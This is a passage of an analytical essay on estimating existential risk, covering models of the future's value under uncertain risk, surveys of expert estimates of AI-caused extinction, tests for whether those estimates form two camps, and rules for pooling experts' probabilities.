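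The forum essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* applies the point to the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, which put the annual risk of extinction at 0.1%. That risk implies a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that it was at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%. The constant annual risk that would give the same chance is 0.017%, much closer to Ng's 0.01% than to 0.055%, the average of the two.

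None of this applies to a danger that civilization faces only once. The essay distinguishes risks that accumulate with exposure, such as nuclear war, from the risk of a transition, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, which might not persist after the transition. If the transition carries a one-off risk of 10%, the chance of surviving it is 90% over any horizon, whereas a 10% risk in every century would leave a 35% chance of surviving ten centuries. If someone is unsure whether the one-off risk is 1% or 19%, only her average of 10% matters, because the risk is faced only once.

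The learning shown in the table also depends on the danger staying the same. Decades without a nuclear war provide some evidence about the risk of nuclear war, but hardly any about the risk from a pathogen that nobody has built yet.

### What a long future is worth

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, measures what existential risk does to the value of the future, with a model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence is worth the same amount v, every century carries the same risk r, and every catastrophe is an extinction that leaves nothing of value. Humanity gets the value of the first century with probability 1 − r, that of the second with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The sum of this series is

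V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v. Someone who thinks these two risks are equally likely should value the future at about 500v, but if she put her average risk of 10.05% into the formula, she would get about 9v.

Nearly all of the 500v comes from the low-risk world, and even a small credence in that world changes the answer. If she gave it only 1%, the future would be worth about 14v, more than three times the value calculated from her new average risk of 19.8%.

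This can happen without two peaks. If r is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 20%, the average of (1 − r)/r is infinite, because values of r very close to zero contribute without limit. The average becomes finite if there is a limit on how long humanity could last. With a limit of a billion years, the future is worth about 74v, compared with 9v at the average risk of 10%. The result depends mainly on how much credence goes to very low risks, which is probably the hardest part of the distribution to estimate.

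### What a cut in risk is worth

Knowing that the future is valuable isn't enough to work out the value of reducing this century's risk. Suppose each century has value v if humanity survives it, and carries risk r. Surviving this century secures v and leaves humanity facing the same prospect again, so survival is worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing later risks, raises the chance of survival by fr. Its value is therefore fr × v/r, or fv.

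A proportional cut in risk is worth the same whatever the risk r is, so uncertainty about r doesn't affect its value. Thorstad points out that halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, and that neither can be worth more than one additional century. An absolute cut, which lowers the risk by a fixed amount f, is worth fv/r, where v is the value of one century, so it is worth less when the risk is higher.

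Thorstad's later paper, *High risk, low reward*, uses these results against people who think that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Their pessimism either weakens their case or makes no difference to it, although it seems to strengthen it. The paper extends the argument to actions that reduce the risk in every century, and to futures in which the value of a century grows linearly or quadratically with time. The table adds a person who thinks a risk of 20% and a risk of 0.1% are equally likely.

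| Action | Value if r is 20% | Value if r is 0.1% | Average of the two | Value at the average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut this century's risk by a tenth | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Cut this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points | 0.0005v | 0.1v | 0.05v | 0.001v |
| Cut every century's risk by a tenth | 0.56v | 111v | 56v | 1.1v |
| Cut this century's risk by a tenth, with linear growth | 0.5v | 100v | 50v | 1v |
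| Cut this century's risk by a tenth, with quadratic growth | 4.5v | 199,900v | about 100,000v | 19v |

In every row but the first, uncertainty about r makes the action at least 50 times as valuable as it would be if calculated from the average risk. So Thorstad's argument is strongest against people who are confident that the risk is high. Someone whose average risk is 10% because she is unsure whether it is 20% or 0.1% can still attach enormous value to reducing risk, at least if value grows.

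Almost all of that value, however, comes from the world in which the risk was low to begin with, as Thorstad's analysis predicts, so her reason isn't pessimism. The second row also assumes that the same effort removes 0.01 percentage points of risk in both worlds. That could be true of a danger whose size she knows, such as one kind of asteroid. If she doesn't know how large the danger itself is, a proportional cut seems the more natural assumption, and without growth, the uncertainty then no longer affects the value.

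In the model, the risk is also the same in every century. Many pessimists believe in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives. Thorstad accepts that their position would then hold, provided the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 20v instead of 0.1v. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth about 2.8v, and if it lasts twenty, about 0.4v.

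Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported, but even a small probability that it is true can matter. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests giving a probability of 5% or 10% to some development that would secure humanity's long-term survival, such as a benign AI system with a permanent advantage over its rivals. Suppose someone gives 5% to a fall in risk after this century and 95% to a permanent risk of 20%. A one-tenth cut is then worth about 1.1v, eleven times its value without the hypothesis. One reader asked why the figure should be 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, and the essay's author replied that it was a subjective judgement. The cut is worth about 0.2v at 0.5% and about 10v at 50%. Uncertainty about future risk therefore weakens Thorstad's conclusion but doesn't support a definite alternative.

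### How much difference can effort make?

All of these calculations take the size of the cut in risk as given, but how much a given effort can cut the risk may depend on how high the risk is. Extra work may achieve little if the problem is almost certain to be solved without it or is almost impossible to solve. It may achieve the most when success and failure are both realistic possibilities.

A logistic curve is a simple way to model how effort reduces risk. Each unit of effort lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by the same amount, k, so a little extra effort lowers the probability of catastrophe, p, by k × p(1 − p) per unit. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only 0.0099 when p is 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99% has the same average risk as someone sure that it is 50%, but should expect a little extra effort to reduce the risk by only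 about a twenty-fifth as much.

The average of p(1 − p) equals m(1 − m) minus the variance of p, where m is the average risk. So for a given average risk, the further apart the two possible risks are, the less we should expect a small effort to achieve. If they were 27% and 73% instead of 1% and 99%, the expected effect would be nearly four fifths of what it would be at a known risk of 50%.

This result applies only to small efforts. An effort big enough to cut a known risk of 50% to 1% would also cut a risk of 99% to 50%. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, that effort lowers the average risk by 25 percentage points, about half as much as when the risk is known to be 50%. An effort twice that size lowers the risk by about 50 points in both cases. If the risk is in fact 99%, the first units of effort seem useless, but later ones reduce the risk substantially. A funder who judged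 a large programme by its first small grant could therefore wrongly abandon it.

The logistic argument also assumes that effort cannot change which world we are in. That holds if the worlds differ in a fixed fact, such as how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But the high-risk world might be one in which anybody can build a dangerous system, and the low-risk world one in which only a few careful developers can. Policy could then shift probability from the high-risk world to the low-risk one, and each percentage point shifted would cut the overall risk by 0.98 percentage points. The same 1%-or-99% split can therefore make a problem look almost hopeless or unusually promising, depending on what people can influence.

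### When it pays to find out

If a forecaster thinks a risk is either 2% or 60%, learning which it is could change what she ought to do, whereas someone who knows that the risk is exactly 31% has nothing more to learn about its size.

Suppose a surviving future is worth 1 and extinction 0, and a precaution would remove the risk completely but permanently make civilization 5% less valuable, like the world government discussed earlier. Without further information, she should take the precaution, since it guarantees 0.95 and doing nothing is worth 0.69 on average. If she could first find out which world she is in, she would take it only in the high-risk world. She would then get 0.98 half the time and 0.95 the other half, an average of 0.965. The information is therefore worth 0.015, as much as removing a 1.5% risk of extinction.

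Information is valuable only if it could change her choice. If the precaution reduced the future's value by just 1%, she would take it in both worlds, so learning which world she was in would not help her. Even if it reduced that value by 5%, a study that identified the right world 80% of the time would be worthless to her. After a reassuring result, she would still give the high-risk world a 20% chance, which leaves the risk at 13.6%, so she would take the precaution anyway. The study would have to be right about 95% of the time to change her decision.

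Surviving a period of exposure is also evidence that the risk is low, and it takes no effort to collect. But this evidence accumulates slowly if each period lasts a century, and if the risk is high, the person facing it may not live to use it.

### A survey turned into a distribution of risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Alex Bates, who posts as Froolow, argues that the distribution of risk matters at least as much as any central estimate. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave the essay a $25,000 third prize in a contest on AI, but noted that its judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

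Bates started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an AI catastrophe requires six things to happen in turn. For example, building AI systems that seek power in unintended ways has to be easier than building safe ones, and their power has to grow until they permanently disempower humanity. Bates surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people discuss such risks, 14 of whom considered themselves at least partly expert. Every respondent estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

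Multiplying one person's six answers gives that person's overall estimate. Bates instead ran 5,000 simulations. Each drew an answer to every step at random from the whole group, so one product could combine six people's answers. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates concluded that the risk of this catastrophe is more likely than not under 3%.

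Multiplying a chain of probabilities often gives a low result, because one low answer can sharply reduce the product and no later answer can raise it. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give about 1.3%, and a further answer of 100% would leave that unchanged.

The essay's headline estimate was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds across the simulations. Multiplying the arithmetic averages of the answers to each step gives 9.74%, and the arithmetic average of the simulations was about 9.65%. The choice of average mattered because the fund that announced the contest had said a probability of 3% would be low enough to change its direction. If the simulations represent worlds we might be in, the probability of catastrophe is their arithmetic average, whichever average suits a group of experts. A commenter pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. These worlds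 alone contribute at least 2.66 percentage points to the arithmetic average, more than the entire headline estimate.

Bates borrowed the method from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in such a large universe. If a coin toss had decided between ten billion alien civilizations and none, the average would be five billion, but an empty sky would not be surprising. The average is misleading there because we want to know the probability that any civilizations exist, not how many to expect. With a catastrophe, we are averaging probabilities, so the average is the probability we want.

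Bates replied to this kind of criticism with the example of a house that has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then says that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance, and all others 1%. The owner should now find out who did the wiring, then replace it if it was Smith or save money on insurance if it wasn't. This is a good defence of looking at distributions. On these figures, there is about an 18% chance that Smith wired the house, and a fire in the first year would raise that to 92%. But until the owner learns more about the wiring, the chance of a fire this year is still 10%, and no other average of 1% and 50% would give fair odds for a bet on it.

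### Optimists who are optimistic at every step

Another commenter objected to mixing different people's answers. Suppose Aida gives each of the six steps a probability of 10% and Bjorn gives each 99%. Aida's overall estimate is one in a million and Bjorn's is about 94%, so their average is about 47%. If we instead draw each step's answer independently from one of the two, the average answer to each step is 54.5%, and the average overall risk is 0.545⁶, or about 2.6%.

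Drawing each answer independently almost eliminates Bjorn's view. All six answers come from him in only one simulation in 64, and a single answer from Aida brings the product below 10%. About 89% of the simulations give a risk under 1%, although half the respondents put it at 94%. Yet Aida and Bjorn probably disagree about every step for the same reason, such as how controllable they expect advanced AI to be. If Bjorn turned out to be wrong about the first step, we should trust his other answers less.

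The direction of the error depends on the model. If any one of six events would cause a catastrophe, and Aida gave each a 1% probability while Bjorn gave each 90%, their overall estimates would average 53%. Mixing their answers independently for each event would raise that to 97%. Several commenters thought that AI could cause a catastrophe by many alternative routes, and that a model with a single chain of required events would therefore understate the risk.

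Bates called correlation the strongest argument against the method, but gave evidence that its effect was limited. Respondents' answers were more correlated than chance would produce, but mostly on the step about how hard it is to build safe systems, and merging closely related steps didn't change the general pattern. Bates also multiplied each respondent's own six answers, instead of mixing answers from different respondents. This raised the geometric mean of the odds from 1.6% to about 2.3%, and the arithmetic mean from roughly 9.6% to about 17.3%, though missing answers may explain part of the difference. Bates accepted that mixing might have lowered the result by about half, and thought this tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more.

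That seems fair for the claim that low-risk combinations are common. It is more of a problem when deciding how much to spend, because expected losses are proportional to the arithmetic average, and mixing cut that average by more than two fifths. The low end of the distribution is also sensitive to extreme answers. When Bates reran the analysis without the most extreme answers to each step, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

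For Aida and Bjorn, Bates preferred 0.4%, the geometric mean of their overall odds. Bates argued that an arithmetic average would treat Aida's one in a million as though it were about 1%, an error of several orders of magnitude. But replacing one in a million with 1% would move the arithmetic average of 47% by only half a percentage point. The difference between those two estimates would matter a great deal for the long-run value of the future, which depends on 1/r, but hardly at all for a single catastrophe.

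The survey also did not ask people how uncertain they were. One respondent might believe that survival will depend on something like a coin toss in 2040, and another that building safe AI is equally likely to be very easy or nearly impossible. Both would report a risk of 50%. The second thinks there is something to discover now and that a little extra effort would achieve almost nothing. The first disagrees with both claims. The spread of answers across the 42 people measures how much they disagree with each other, and it would look the same whether each of them resembled the first respondent or the second.

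## How far apart are expert estimates of catastrophe, and do they form two groups?

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction range from zero to near certainty. One group with widely varying opinions could produce this range, as could the two camps that people often describe. Surveys since 2022 measure the range well but provide much less evidence about how the estimates are distributed within it.

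### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological risks or existential risk in general. The others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and had financial incentives to persuade one another.

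According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

Superforecasters and experts differed most about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 88 superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. The AI experts' median was 3%, with an interval of 0.49% to 10%. For extinction from nuclear war, the superforecasters' median was 0.074%, and the nuclear specialists' was again higher. The organisers asked about extinction from pathogens only in surveys before and after the main tournament. Fourteen biorisk experts completed the first survey and seven the second, too few to show much about how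 expert opinion is distributed.

How far apart the medians are depends on whether we compare them by ratio or by difference.

| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | about 37 | 1.1 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | about 8 | 2.6 |

The ratio between the two sides' estimates was largest for the near future, while the difference was largest for the end of the century. The ratio matters more for estimating the value of a long future, and the difference matters more for betting on a single catastrophe.

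Disagreement within each group was far larger than the gap between the medians. For extinction from AI by 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Two of the 29 AI experts gave extremely low answers, and the rest were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a thousand to near certainty. A single answer of 99% adds 3.4 percentage points to the mean of 29 answers, which is more than the group's median.

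Some of the spread may come from how people express small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for the total risk of extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% if it asked for a percentage, and one in 30 million if it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. Specialists probably have steadier views, but the format likely affects their answers too.

### Why discussion didn't bring the two sides together

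Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. By the agreement theorems mentioned earlier, the participants must have started from different beliefs, failed to learn each other's real opinions, or reasoned imperfectly.

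Their track records don't show who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025, on which superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. The specialists' accuracy on these questions was not meaningfully related to their long-term estimates of risk. Those worried about AI and those sceptical had also made similar near-term predictions, so the results could hardly have favoured either side.

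The institute later ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. One group was concerned about AI and the other was sceptical of the danger, and their forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI differed by roughly 20 percentage points. They looked for questions that would soon have an answer and might change their minds. The answer to even a good question would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one point.

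The two groups agreed more about the next thousand years. Asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Because this question also covers outcomes much milder than extinction, we can't tell from the comparison whether the groups disagree mainly about how soon serious harm will come or about how severe it will be.

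More recent forecasts suggest that estimates also depend on how fast experts expect AI to progress. In May and June 2026, a panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose two experts accept both figures, but one gives slow progress a 90% chance and rapid progress 10%, while the other gives the reverse. Their overall estimates would be 2.8% and 9.2%, even though they agree about the risk at each speed.

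The superforecasters on this panel gave a higher median probability than the experts did (70% versus 62%) to an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The disagreement in the tournament therefore seems to be partly about whether serious accidents could escalate to extinction.

### What AI researchers say

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the individual answers and found that the mean was 16.2% and the middle 90% ranged from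 0% to 70%.

AI Impacts collected a fourth round of answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. The organisers invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% responded, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people invited by mistake. The survey probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less in the six venues the organisers sampled from.

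| Who answered | Question | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | "extremely bad" long-run outcome of advanced AI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | part of the 1,489 who answered one of three wordings | 10% | 18.3% |
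| Leaders and thinkers in existential-risk and AI-safety work, 2026 | extinction or disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| Language models, 2026 | extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 241 | 10.0% | 10.2% |

In the four human samples, the mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. The next section covers which average a decision-maker should use.

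Only a small change in opinion was needed to double the researchers' median from 5% to 10%. In 2023, 47% of those who answered this question gave at least 10%. In the fourth survey, 51% did, across the three wordings. Because people favour round numbers, few answers lie between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other when the share giving at least 10% passes one half. The mean rose by about two percentage points, which is a better indication of how much opinion moved.

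The same jump occurred between two wordings of the question in 2023. When Grace and colleagues asked about human inability to control AI causing the same outcome, 51% gave at least 10%, so the median was at least 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, and a gap of four percentage points between samples of this size could easily be chance.

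The survey also gives some evidence about whether outcomes cluster near the extremes. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median was 10% for the best category and 5% for the worst, so the typical respondent seems to have placed most of the probability in between. That doesn't refute Dichotomy, because the survey didn't define how much better each category is than the next. A future that is "on balance good" could still be worth less than a thousandth of the best one.

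The language model estimates in the last row come from Kauk's own experiment, in which the estimates from the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the estimates are probably not independent and may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. A single narrow peak can therefore come from many sources repeating the same material.

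*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Catastrophic outcomes here include a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so these figures don't conflict with much lower estimates of extinction. The final answers are less useful for detecting camps, because participants in a Delphi study usually see a summary of the group's answers between rounds and may have revised their own towards the middle.

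### How to tell two groups from one wide one

The simplest check for two groups is a density plot, which replaces each answer with a small bump and adds the bumps together. Wide bumps can merge two real groups, and narrow ones can produce a peak at every popular answer, so two peaks that appear at only one bump width are weak evidence of two groups.

The dip test, which J. A. and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985, doesn't require the analyst to choose a width. It uses the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of answers at or below each value. The dip is the largest vertical gap between this curve and the cumulative curve of the closest distribution with only one peak. The analyst then draws many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution and counts how often their dip is at least as large.

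A mixture fit compares one bell curve with two. Two curves always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst has to penalize the three parameters that the second curve adds (a mean, a standard deviation and a share of the respondents). Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule, the second curve must raise the log-likelihood by more than 1.5 × ln n, where n is the number of answers. That is about 6.7 for 88 answers and 10.8 for 1,321.

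Data can pass this test without having two peaks. Men's and women's heights, for example, come from two bell curves but have one peak when combined. Two curves can also fit a single lopsided group better than one curve does, because the second curve covers the long tail.

Round numbers are a problem for all three methods. Many people answer 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%, and enough identical answers can make the dip test reject a single peak even if the underlying opinions have one. One remedy is to spread each rounded answer over the values it might stand for, such as 7% to 15% for an answer of 10%, and repeat the test several times. Zeros need separate treatment because they have no finite position on a logarithmic or log-odds scale. Plotting them all at one in a quadrillion, for example, creates a peak at a position the analyst chose.

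Gaps often appear by chance in small samples. If opinion is spread evenly on a logarithmic axis from 0.1% to 100% and we survey 15 people, on average five will fall in the middle third, between 1% and 10%. But there is about an 8% chance that two or fewer will, which would look like two camps with almost nobody between them. With 150 people, so small a share would almost never fall in the middle third by chance.

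### Two peaks on one scale, one on the other

Each of these methods gives a result that applies only to the scale used. For example, if experts' log-odds follow a single bell curve centred on zero (a probability of 50%) and the curve is wide enough, the same estimates have two peaks when plotted as probabilities.

To convert a density from log-odds to probability, we multiply it by 1/(p(1 − p)), because equal steps in log-odds cover less probability near 0 and 1. This factor is 4 at 50% and about 21 at 5% or 95%. As we move away from the centre, the bell curve falls but the factor rises.

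Let x be the log-odds and v the variance of the bell curve. Near the centre, the logarithm of the bell curve falls by x²/(2v), and the logarithm of the factor rises by about x²/4. When v is greater than 2, the rise is larger than the fall, so the density has a low point at 50% and a peak on either side.

| Standard deviation in log-odds | Variance | Middle two thirds of answers | Peaks on the probability scale |
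|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27% to 73% | one, at 50% |
| 1.41 | 2 | 20% to 80% | one, very flat, at 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 12% to 88% | two, at about 2% and 98% |
| 3 | 9 | 5% to 95% | two, at about 0.01% and 99.99% |

The experts in the last row differ by degree around a common centre and do not form separate groups. The peaks appear because the probability scale compresses strong opinions into narrow ranges near 0 and 1.

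Actual surveys have centres well below 50%, where a bell curve in log-odds must have a larger variance to produce two peaks on the probability scale. For a curve centred on 5%, the variance must exceed about 6.4. The upper end of the 2023 answers, 70%, is 3.8 log-odds units above the median. If 5% of the curve lies beyond that point, its standard deviation is about 2.3 and its variance about 5.3, which is too small for two peaks. The curve has one peak, very near zero, and a long tail.

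This single curve also matches other features of the survey. Its mean is about 15.5% and its standard deviation is 22 percentage points, compared with 16.2% and 23 in Kauk. In the fourth survey, 26% of answers were 25% or higher. A bell curve that matches this share and has a median of 10% has a mean of about 18.3%, close to the 18.2% that Portfolio gives for the three wordings together.

But two camps would match the 2023 figures about as well. If 80% of respondents said 5% and 20% said 60%, the median would be 5%, the mean 16% and the standard deviation 22 points. With some variation inside each camp, the range would be similar too. Distinguishing one long spread from a majority with a separate, alarmed minority therefore requires the individual answers, not just the published summary figures.

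### Where the evidence points

The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters had different medians, but combining their answers probably wouldn't produce two peaks. If the AI experts' answers are spread roughly evenly from 0.1% to 100% on a logarithmic axis, their standard deviation is a factor of about 7. If the superforecasters varied only that much, the two groups' centres would have to be more than two standard deviations apart, a factor of about 55, to create a dip between them. Their medians differ by a factor of 8, and the superforecasters varied more. The answers don't exactly follow the bell curves that this threshold assumes, but the gap between the medians is far below it.

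The tournament's forecasts of nuclear extinction are a useful comparison from outside AI because the institute published the individual answers. On a logarithmic axis, the superforecasters' estimates for 2100 form roughly a single hump around one in a thousand, with one outlier at one in a trillion and no sign of two camps. The 14 nuclear experts' estimates are too few to show the shape of their distribution.

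The adversarial collaboration has two camps because it recruited people from opposite sides. It is good evidence about why they disagree, but it provides no evidence of how many experts are in each camp or between them.

The most direct claim that AI experts are polarized comes from Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which found that many experts skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the survey for the claims that experts form two polarized camps and that unequal exposure to these ideas explains part of their disagreement. Unequal exposure could plausibly explain a divide in outlook, but people with opposite attitudes to AI safety could still give probability estimates that overlap heavily.

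Lists of famous people's estimates may make the divide look sharper than it is, because journalists have more reason to quote people with striking views than the many researchers who would say 3% or 5%. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned figures of about 10–25%, and it associates the AI researcher Yann LeCun with a scenario in which the risk is below 0.01%.

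Nobody appears to have published a dip test or a mixture fit for any of these surveys. Kauk's test showed that the 2023 respondents clearly varied more than the language models, but a difference in spread doesn't show how many peaks a distribution has. The headline results of the institute's 2026 panel are medians, which don't show this either. AI Impacts' 2023 survey is the best candidate for a test because its individual answers are public and more than a thousand people answered the same question. The test would have to allow for rounded answers and zeros, and the analyst should report the results on both the probability and the log-odds scale.

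## How should several experts' probabilities of one catastrophe be combined?

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Using these answers in an expected-value calculation requires combining them into one probability, and the expected loss is about three times as large with the mean as with the median.

### Four rules for one event

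Suppose n experts give probabilities p₁ to pₙ for the same yes/no event. The linear pool is w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights are not negative and sum to one. With equal weights, it is the arithmetic mean.

The geometric mean of odds is O = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o₁ to oₙ are the experts' odds. The pooled probability is O/(1 + O), and averaging the log-odds gives the same result. If two experts say 10% and 1%, their odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, the geometric mean is about 1 to 29.8, and the pooled probability is about 3.2%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 5.5%.

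The median is the middle answer, or the average of the middle two if the number of experts is even. Extremizing is a further step that raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than one. This multiplies the log-odds by d, which moves the probability away from one half.

| Experts' estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Geometric mean extremized, d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
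| 10% and 1% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 1.40%, 2.21%, 0.39% and 0.40% | 1.10% | 0.90% | 0.84% | 0.08% |
| 10% and 0.1% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.04% | 0.11% |
| Five at 2% and five at 60% | 31% | 31% | 15% | 7% |

The second row contains four estimates of the chance of nuclear war in a given year, which Luisa Rodriguez combined with the arithmetic mean. Switching to the geometric mean of odds lowers the result by about a quarter. Extremizing lowers it to a fifth of the lowest estimate, which is hard to defend unless the experts are underconfident or each knows something the others don't.

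The arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by no more than about three percentage points when all the estimates lie between 10% and 90%. They diverge when some estimates are very low, as is common for catastrophes.

### Updating before or after pooling

One argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether we combine the experts' opinions before or after updating on new evidence, provided they agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose the experts at 10% and 1% both learn of a near miss that is nine times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by nine, so the first moves to 50% and the second to 8.3%. The arithmetic mean is then 29.2%, but if we average the original opinions first and then update the resulting 5.5%, we get 34.4%. The geometric mean of odds gives 23.2% in either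 order.

A rule is externally Bayesian if updating the experts' probabilities on shared information and then combining them gives the same result as combining them first and then updating. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend this property partly by arguing that without it, someone who controls when information comes out could steer the group's opinion.

In *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, Genest (1984) proved that, under regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only formula with this property. For a yes/no event, the logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean of the experts' odds. The theorem doesn't require equal weights, so a rule that adopts one expert's opinion also qualifies. Genest, McConway and Schervish later described every externally Bayesian formula in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*.

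Dietrich and List explain that the wider family includes rules whose weights depend on the opinions themselves. Evidence that everyone interprets alike shifts all the experts' log-odds by the same amount, so the gap between any two experts' log-odds doesn't change. A rule could therefore give extra weight to the more worried expert whenever the gap is wide and still be externally Bayesian. Dietrich and List regard the conditions that exclude such rules as technical and not compelling in themselves, so the common claim that only the geometric mean makes a group behave like a Bayesian is too strong.

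The arithmetic mean also has a defence. If we think one of the two experts has the right model but don't know which, the near miss is evidence about which one to trust. Suppose the near miss had a 90% probability if the catastrophe is coming and 10% if not. The first expert then gave it an 18% chance and the second 10.8%, so the first should now get five eighths of the weight. With those weights, the average of 50% and 8.3% is 34.4%, the same as when we pooled first. The order of pooling and updating mattered before because we kept the weights equal even though one expert had predicted the evidence better.

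### Several outcomes that exclude one another

When there are more than two possible outcomes, the arithmetic mean has the advantage that the combined probabilities still add up to 100%. Mennen's essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of three events, A, B and C, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds, applied to each event separately, gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. The arithmetic mean gives each event one third.

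The three results can be rescaled to sum to one. The logarithmic pool does this by definition, since it averages the experts' probabilities for each possibility and then rescales. But as Mennen points out, the probability of A then depends on which other events the experts discuss. It is 32.5% if they discuss only A and 33.3% if they discuss all three.

The discrepancy can be much larger for catastrophes. Suppose one expert gives a 9% chance of extinction from AI and 1% from a pathogen, the other gives the reverse, and both treat these as the only possible causes. Both put the total risk at 10%, so pooling their totals gives 10% under either rule. Applying the logarithmic pool to the three outcomes instead gives 3.1% for AI, 3.1% for a pathogen and 93.8% for survival, so the total risk falls to 6.2%. That is more than a third lower than the total both experts gave, only because they disagree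 about the cause. The reduction could be reasonable if each expert has evidence against the danger the other fears, but not if they merely know different fields.

Linear pooling never does this. Dietrich and List report a theorem, due to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway, about cases with at least three possibilities. In these cases, linear pools are the only rules that both preserve unanimous opinions and make the group's probability for each event depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. The theorem doesn't cover a single yes/no event, where both rules give probabilities that sum to one, but it applies once somebody divides the catastrophe by cause or date.

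### What the experts know

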